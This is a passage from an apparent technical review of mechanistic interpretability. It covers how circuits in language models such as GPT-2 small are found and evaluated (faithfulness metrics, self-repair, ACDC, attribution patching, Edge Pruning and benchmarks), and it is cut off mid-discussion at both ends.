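The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also did not explain what the MLPs do, although the model clearly needs them for this task. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

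### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, the team defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact. They replaced each activation outside $C$ with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the ordinary test sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every one of those sentences repeats a name.

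**Faithfulness** compares the circuit with the full model, $M$:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them matches the model perfectly until a researcher ablates that mechanism. The circuit then fails, while the full model still works. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay close after the same ablation. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

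$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

There are too many sets to test every one. The team tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the scores were small. They then searched for the worst case by adding one part at a time to $K$. The circuit failed this test, the hardest one, with scores as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not work out what was missing from the circuit.

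**Minimality** requires every part $v$ of the circuit to make a difference. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which this score is high:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Ablating $K$ beforehand removes other heads that might do the same job. For example, with all four S-inhibition heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 raised it to 1.01. This gave the head a score of 0.77, about 22% of the full model's logit difference. Every head scored at least 1%, but two of the backup name movers barely reached that.

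Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit with half as many heads as the 26-head circuit, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and the three less distinct heads. The smaller circuit had a smaller faithfulness gap, only 0.1, but random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

Averages can also hide failures on particular prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 similar prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the first word was the right name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. (Any other word counted as a failure, so the model need not have chosen the wrong person.)

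A later form of these scores takes account of how well the model does when everything is ablated, written $F(\varnothing)$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this form, following Marks and colleagues:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

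A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, since ablating the circuit should reduce performance as much as ablating the whole model. This version of completeness is easier to compute but less demanding, because it tests only the case in which $K$ is the entire circuit.

The faithfulness score depends on the baseline, which is the logit difference of the fully ablated model. If the baseline is 0, the 26-head circuit scores $3.10/3.56 = 0.87$, as before. If it were 1, the same circuit would score $2.10/2.56 = 0.82$. The score also depends on the kind of ablation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed for this circuit.

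### Backup heads and self-repair

When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads now had the largest direct effects on the answer. They selected eight of these as backup name movers. In ordinary runs, four of the eight behave much like the name movers, and the rest have more varied attention patterns. After the ablation, the negative name movers lowered the score for "Mary" less, and head 10.7 even raised it.

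Someone who saw only the 5% drop would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they contribute more directly to the right answer than any other heads in the intact model. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the right token's logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect (DE):

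$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Ablating heads one at a time also works poorly for finding the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A method that compares the heads before and after removing the name movers raised this to 94%, but it only works if researchers already know which heads are the name movers.

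Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 prompts about facts. Often a later attention layer increased its direct effect, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

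Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. It was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Some of it comes from the final normalisation step rather than from backup parts. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream's vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. They estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. They also report that GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text with no ablation, so the name "backup" is misleading.

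Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from parts that were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the later part appears to have made up the other 0.7.

To test this, they varied the strength of the original signal instead of only removing it. A true backup should stay inactive until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach changed in proportion, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that counterweights cause much of the effect, but another mechanism could explain the other three heads. Parts of a model also often oppose each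 other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit analysis can often work despite self-repair, because it only needs to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and partial repair still leaves a visible effect. This argument is weaker for the name movers, because the repair there was almost complete.

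### Greater-than, a circuit that depends on MLPs

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching to find a circuit in which MLPs perform the main computation. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small gives most of its probability to two-digit endings above 32. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the last position, and MLPs 8 to 11 use it to raise the scores of later years. The total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones was 81.7% for the full model, 72.7% with only the circuit's connections intact, and −36.6% with the circuit corrupted and the rest intact. In MLP 10, the combined output of the ten most important neurons roughly makes the comparison, though no single neuron does. The circuit also operates when a prompt gives the year a war ended and calls for the year it started,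 so the model wrongly predicts a later year.

### What the study gave and what it cost

The indirect-object study described a mechanism specific enough to test. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about Mary to the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. But the simple rule does not explain why the model still ranked "Mary" higher in the other 77% of cases. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the isolated circuit outperforms the full model on such prompts.

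The circuit explains only how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in 15 very similar sentence templates. Five researchers had to trace the connections one class of attention heads at a time and design separate experiments to work out what each class does. Later methods automate much of the search for connections, but not the interpretation of each head.

It is also unclear how far the details apply to other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the team again found a few heads with large direct effects on the output, but some of them did not attend to the names. Retraining the same model can also change the result. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. They looked for the smallest group of heads whose outputs, when copied from a prompt with a different answer,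 switched the model to that answer more than 90% of the time. This group had one head in one run and five in another, although the two models solved the task with 99% and 97% accuracy.

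## Automatic search for circuits, from 2023

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit one receiver at a time, and much of that work followed a routine that a program can carry out. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the usual way of finding a circuit into three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a metric that measures it.
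2. Choose the graph, including what counts as a node.
3. Patch repeatedly, to remove every part and connection that the behaviour does not need.

They automated the third step, but the first two still depend on a researcher's judgement. For the greater-than behaviour, for example, someone had to think of corrupted prompts in which the start year ends in 01, so that almost any end year is valid.

### ACDC, one edge at a time

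The team's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph $G$ and removes edges until a small subgraph $H$ is left. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Set $H$ equal to $G$, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first node and go through its incoming edges, starting with those from the latest layers.
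4. Replace one edge's activation with its corrupted value and run the model on the original prompts. Edges removed earlier also carry their corrupted values. Call this smaller graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
5. Remove the edge for good if
$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$
and otherwise restore it.
6. Move on to the next node, and stop after the last one.

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the subgraph's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

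The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, which can become large after thousands of removals. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the results, as it did in one of the team's tasks. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

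Results on other tasks depended heavily on what replaced the activations and on the metric. Two of the test models were tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer, so the team knew the right circuits. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it used activations from corrupted inputs. On the indirect-object task, it did worse with the logit difference than with the KL divergence, but it did well at completing Python documentation with that task's own metric.

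The metric also affects which heads the search can find. Ablating a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a search designed to keep the logit difference high removes the head's edges. The KL divergence responds to changes in either direction, but even with this metric ACDC found the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

### What one test per edge costs

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, which is feasible for GPT-2 small. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed ACDC on one H100 GPU. It took 18,783 seconds (about 5.2 hours) with 200 indirect-object prompts and more than eleven hours with 400.

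The number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads, a common design at about 70 billion parameters, has 3,160 pairs of layers. Each pair of layers contains 64 × 64 pairs of heads, so one head can feed another in about 13 million ways. Counting the query, key and value inputs separately, as in the figure of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, triples this to about 39 million.

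That is about 1,200 times as many edges as in GPT-2 small, and each run needs more than 500 times as much computation. The five-hour search would take roughly 400 years on the same GPU.

Smaller nodes make the problem worse. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron appears once at every position. Even without testing the connections, patching every node would take 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts.

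### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $s(e)$ be the metric when an edge carries the activation $e$ and everything before it runs normally. Patching changes the activation from $e_{\text{clean}}$ to $e_{\text{corr}}$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $s$ as a straight line near the clean value, gives

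$$s(e_{\text{corr}}) - s(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial s}{\partial e}\right|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The estimated effect is the activation's change multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes with the activation. If an activation would fall by 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimate is −0.6.

Running the model on each prompt gives the two activations. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, then gives the gradients for the whole model. The method therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many parts the model has.

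Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \nabla_v s$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s clean and corrupted outputs, and $\nabla_v s$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. That input is a sum, so a small change has the same effect whichever term it comes from. One gradient therefore serves every edge into $v$, and each extra edge costs only a multiplication of two vectors. EAP then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

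On two of three tasks, EAP matched the circuits that people had found by hand more closely than ACDC did, even though EAP's estimates were inaccurate. On the Python documentation task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patches and were on average about twice as large as the true effects. Inaccurate estimates can still pick out the few edges that matter from among thousands. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

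EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric. Before any patch, the model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value. The gradient at a minimum is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero.

### Flat gradients, cancellation and noise

The straight-line assumption fails when the metric is flat at the clean activation but not further away. In a toy model with activation $e$ and output $\min(e, 1)$, patching $e$ from a clean value of 3 to a corrupted value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0.

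Hanna and colleagues corrected this error with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v s\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. In the toy model with $m = 5$, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to −1. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice. Averaging also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the metric, because its gradient is not zero on the blended inputs.

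On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest on two tasks. On one of them, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP, which this task needs. But on the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the metric, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patches quickly passed 0.8.

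Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why attribution patching misses important nodes. One is a special case of the flat gradient. When a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in its query or key barely affects the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though the corrupted query might move the attention to a different token. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query and key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

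The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a node adds 2.0 to the metric directly and subtracts 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results, since an accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in all of them.

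AtP\* still only ranks the nodes, so Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top ones to find any that scored too high. To look for nodes that scored too low, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate an upper limit on the effect of any node they have missed. They tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Cancellation tended to be specific to one pair of prompts, so the repeated backward passes helped less when they averaged over many pairs. They are less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and a linear approximation may be inaccurate.

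*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, replaces the gradient itself with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer. It computes these coefficients with an ordinary backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and part of each MLP's nonlinear function.

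For a nonlinear function, the coefficient is the output divided by the input. In the toy model, this is 1/3 at the clean activation, so the estimated effect is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exactly right because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 1.5, the output would stay at 1 and the true effect would be 0, but the estimate would be −0.5. The method is therefore another approximation, and it has to be tested on real models to see whether it is better.

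Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the method with real patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with real patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. They tested eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and found clear gains for MLPs and the residual stream but smaller gains for attention. The method takes more setup because researchers must choose suitable rules for each architecture.

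| Method | Error it corrects | Passes for each pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | None, since it patches for real | One forward pass per edge |
| Attribution patching, EAP | None | Two forward, one backward |
| EAP-IG | Flat gradient at the clean input | About $m$ times as many as EAP, usually with $m = 5$ |
| AtP\* | Saturated attention and cancellation | As for attribution patching, plus the equivalent of up to two forward passes and one backward pass per layer |
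| RelP | Noisy or misleading gradients, especially at MLPs and normalisation steps | Two forward, one backward |

### Learning which edges to keep

The gradient methods score each edge while the rest of the model is intact. If two edges can do the same job, both may get low scores, and a circuit that leaves out both will fail. Learning a mask over all the edges together avoids this problem.

Conmy and colleagues adapted an early version, called subnetwork probing, to search for circuits. It gives every head and MLP a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of its clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts only these values, to keep the output close to the full model's while switching off as many parts as possible. After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1.

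Bhaskar and colleagues put the masks on edges instead, in a method called Edge Pruning. The input to node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{u}\left[\,w_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - w_{uv})\, z'_u\,\right]$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the mask for the edge from $u$. A value of 1 keeps the edge and 0 replaces it with its corrupted activation. The training objective combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a chosen size. Each node now reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. This takes much more memory.

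The Edge Pruning paper compared circuits with about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, found from 200 indirect-object prompts. Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, against 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Choosing at random between the two names in a prompt would give 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits were worse than guessing at this size. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and EAP took 21 seconds. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning was faster, taking 51 minutes while EAP took more than three hours, because EAP has to process every prompt and Edge Pruning's number of training steps was kept fixed.

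The team also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". One version of the prompt gave instructions, and the other gave three worked examples. The circuit for the instruction prompt had 1,041 edges and an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for the example prompt had 1,464 edges and an accuracy of 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in largely the same way.

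So a search can run on a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small and return a tiny circuit that performs almost as well as the full model. But Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

### Regression without patching

All these methods compare a normal run with a corrupted one. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, dispensed with the corrupted run. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each prompt, saves the activations and uses regression to predict later activations from earlier ones. It finds the weights $A$ that minimise

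$$\| X - A^{\top} X \|_F^2 + \lambda \| A \|_1$$

Each row of $X$ holds one component's activations across the prompts, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of component $i$ in the prediction of component $j$. The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Weights from later layers to earlier ones are fixed at zero, and the nonzero weights form the circuit.

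Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Its circuits had an average of 3.16 wrong or missing edges, mostly missing ones, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per task, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. It may not always be faster, because the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of model locations it covers.

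The speed matters most when the nodes are learned features, which can greatly outnumber neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for predicting a person's profession from a biography, compared with 908 seconds for a method based on patching. But that test used features from only one layer, and the team traced feature circuits across layers only in GPT-2 small.

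Like a probe, CircuitLasso finds correlations rather than causal effects. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. The links are better treated as candidates to test by patching than as evidence that one feature influences another.

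### A search in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle used EAP-IG to look for the circuit that determines whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" with a thing. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

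These prompts have no single right answer, so the metric was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. A model passed a pair of prompts if the metric was positive for the first and negative for the second. The models passed 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers kept only the pairs that each model passed and ran the search on 500 of the clearest ones, so the circuits don't explain the models' failures.

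They then took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. It contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models, far more than in the classic GPT-2 circuits. Repeating the search with different samples gave nearly the same edges, and random sets of edges of the same size did not restore the behaviour. Ablating just the 20 highest-scoring edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. A few connections are therefore necessary, but reproducing most of the behaviour takes thousands more.

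The circuits transferred unevenly to new prompts. On sentences from another dataset, with the same nouns as possible answers, three of them scored 70% to 95%, but Qwen's scored only 33%. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the answers, using names instead of common nouns, the circuits scored between 5% and 52%. The full models still scored 84% to 94%, so they must use parts outside the circuits for those cases. The search therefore did not find the models' general mechanism for telling people from things.

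### Connections without an explanation

A graph returned by ACDC can show that head 9.9 sends information to the output, but not that the head copies names. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to establish that. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a non-transformer language model, says the main drawback of the automated methods is that they "do not yet assign interpretations to nodes".

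Punzo and colleagues had to do this part separately. They found that the vectors for the two kinds of verb already differ before the first layer, that the first MLP matters but contributes little directly to the answer, and that later MLPs contribute most. The heads attended to mostly the same words in both kinds of prompt, so the difference probably lies in the information they carry. These results give a rough order of events, but the researchers call them preliminary and did not identify the features that the MLPs represent.

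Larger circuits also leave more work to do after the search. Bhaskar and colleagues reduced CodeLlama's 3.9 million edges to about a thousand, then examined one small region by hand and left the rest for later research.

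## Tests of whether an extracted circuit explains the model, 2024 to 2026

Working out what each node of a circuit does takes a lot of effort, so it helps to check first whether the search found the right nodes. Researchers usually judge this by the circuit's faithfulness, and from 2024 several teams examined what one can conclude from a high faithfulness score.

### One circuit, many scores

The 87% score of Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit came from ablating whole heads at particular token positions, with averages as the replacement values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

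- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, to a median well above 100%.
- Taking the replacement values from single prompts instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position also lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than averaging the logit differences first.

The first result is a problem for Wang and colleagues' claim. They described their circuit as a set of connections, so ablating connections is the closest test of it. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

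Often no choice of ablation is neutral, because the ablation partly defines the task. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny compiled transformers, one of which outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". In this model, the connection from the input to the attention head carries only character positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing this signal with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros removes the positions and breaks the model, which makes the connection seem essential.

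ACDC had done poorly on these models when it used corrupted inputs because Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the circuits that are correct for zero ablation. ACDC and two other methods scored perfectly when their results were compared with the circuits that are correct for corrupted inputs.

The same choice arises in GPT-2. Researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name. If they only want to know how the model chooses between the names, they can use averages over similar sentences, which preserve the information that a name comes next.

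### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that passed the swapping test of causal abstraction. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

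Larger networks had more explanations. The median number found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model performs far more tasks than that, so it may have fewer alternative explanations. XOR is also easy to match, because it has only four distinct inputs apart from the noise added in training.

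Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the indirect-object task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name first on every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The circuits from twenty ordinary searches with different random starting points had 20 edges in common, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one.

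These circuits only had to score the right name above the wrong one, with every other connection set to zero. A stricter target makes the circuits more consistent. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits that matched the model's full output probabilities, any two circuits for this task shared at least 34% of their connections, compared with a minimum of 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the name right.

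The team also found a three-edge circuit that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that normally attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score.

A likely explanation is that the ablation changes which words the head attends to. Its query and key inputs are zero, so it should attend to all words equally. "John" appears twice, so a head that lowers the score of the words it attends to would lower John's score more than Mary's, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a way that the head does not use in the intact model.

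Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. A new search that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The last two results suggest that the edges are essential as a group, but the team found accurate circuits without them when it searched separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

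### Models with a known circuit

If many circuits can pass the test on an ordinary model, one option is to build models whose correct circuit is known. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow given circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the transformer and the program it was meant to follow, and penalised any difference in the results. They also swapped activations in parts of the transformer that the program does not use, and penalised any effect on the output. This second penalty stops the transformer from doing part of the computation outside the intended circuit.

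On the 16 main models, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the known edges best, with no statistically significant difference between them, and plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their training method made gradients unusually small, which would put EAP at a disadvantage. The models are also tiny and perform one task each. Zeroing parts outside the intended circuits still affects some outputs, so these circuits are a valid ground truth only for some kinds of ablation.

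The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, also covers ordinary models. It has four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. No one knows the right circuits in these models, so the benchmark fixes the prompts and replacement values and compares methods by faithfulness. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, the two scores are

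$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

The benchmark tests circuits of about ten sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do well on the task. CMD (circuit–model distance) measures how far the circuits are from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues separated the two measures because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both.

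*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning. Another filtered out edges whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of prompts and negative in others. The table compares these two entries with older methods.

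| Method | CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CPR, indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CMD, easy science questions, Gemma 2 2B | CPR, easy science questions, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | – | 0.68 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.04 | 1.53 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 | 2.43 | – | – |
| Filtered edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

All these methods are far better than random, and the best are nearly tied on CMD. The differences on CPR are larger, but a CPR of 2.43 means the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model did. Such a circuit is useful for finding the parts that support the right answer, but it is a poor description of what the whole model does.

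The ranking of the methods also changes with the task. On the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, plain EAP did better than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.18 compared with 0.22. In a small model with a known indirect-object circuit, EAP was also slightly better at ranking the true edges above the others, scoring 0.73 to EAP-IG's 0.71, where 1 is perfect. This differs from the result of Gupta and colleagues, so neither benchmark supports a single ranking for all uses.

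A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a variable, such as the position of the right answer. Mueller and colleagues found that the best method was distributed alignment search, which trains on labelled examples to find directions along which swapping activations has the predicted effect. In the competition, one team improved on it with non-linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues' objection applies to these mappings, since a flexible enough mapping can do the computation itself.

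### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Benchmarks and search methods use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether choosing by faithfulness yields the better of two circuits of the same size. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained models: indirect objects, greater-than, acronyms and Python documentation.

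They measured each circuit $S$ in two ways. Its faithfulness, $F(S)$, was the negative of the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including its mistakes, and called this $Q(S)$. (For greater-than, $Q$ was the share of valid years.) If $B$ is the better circuit by $Q$ and $W$ is the worse one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

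$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{and} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

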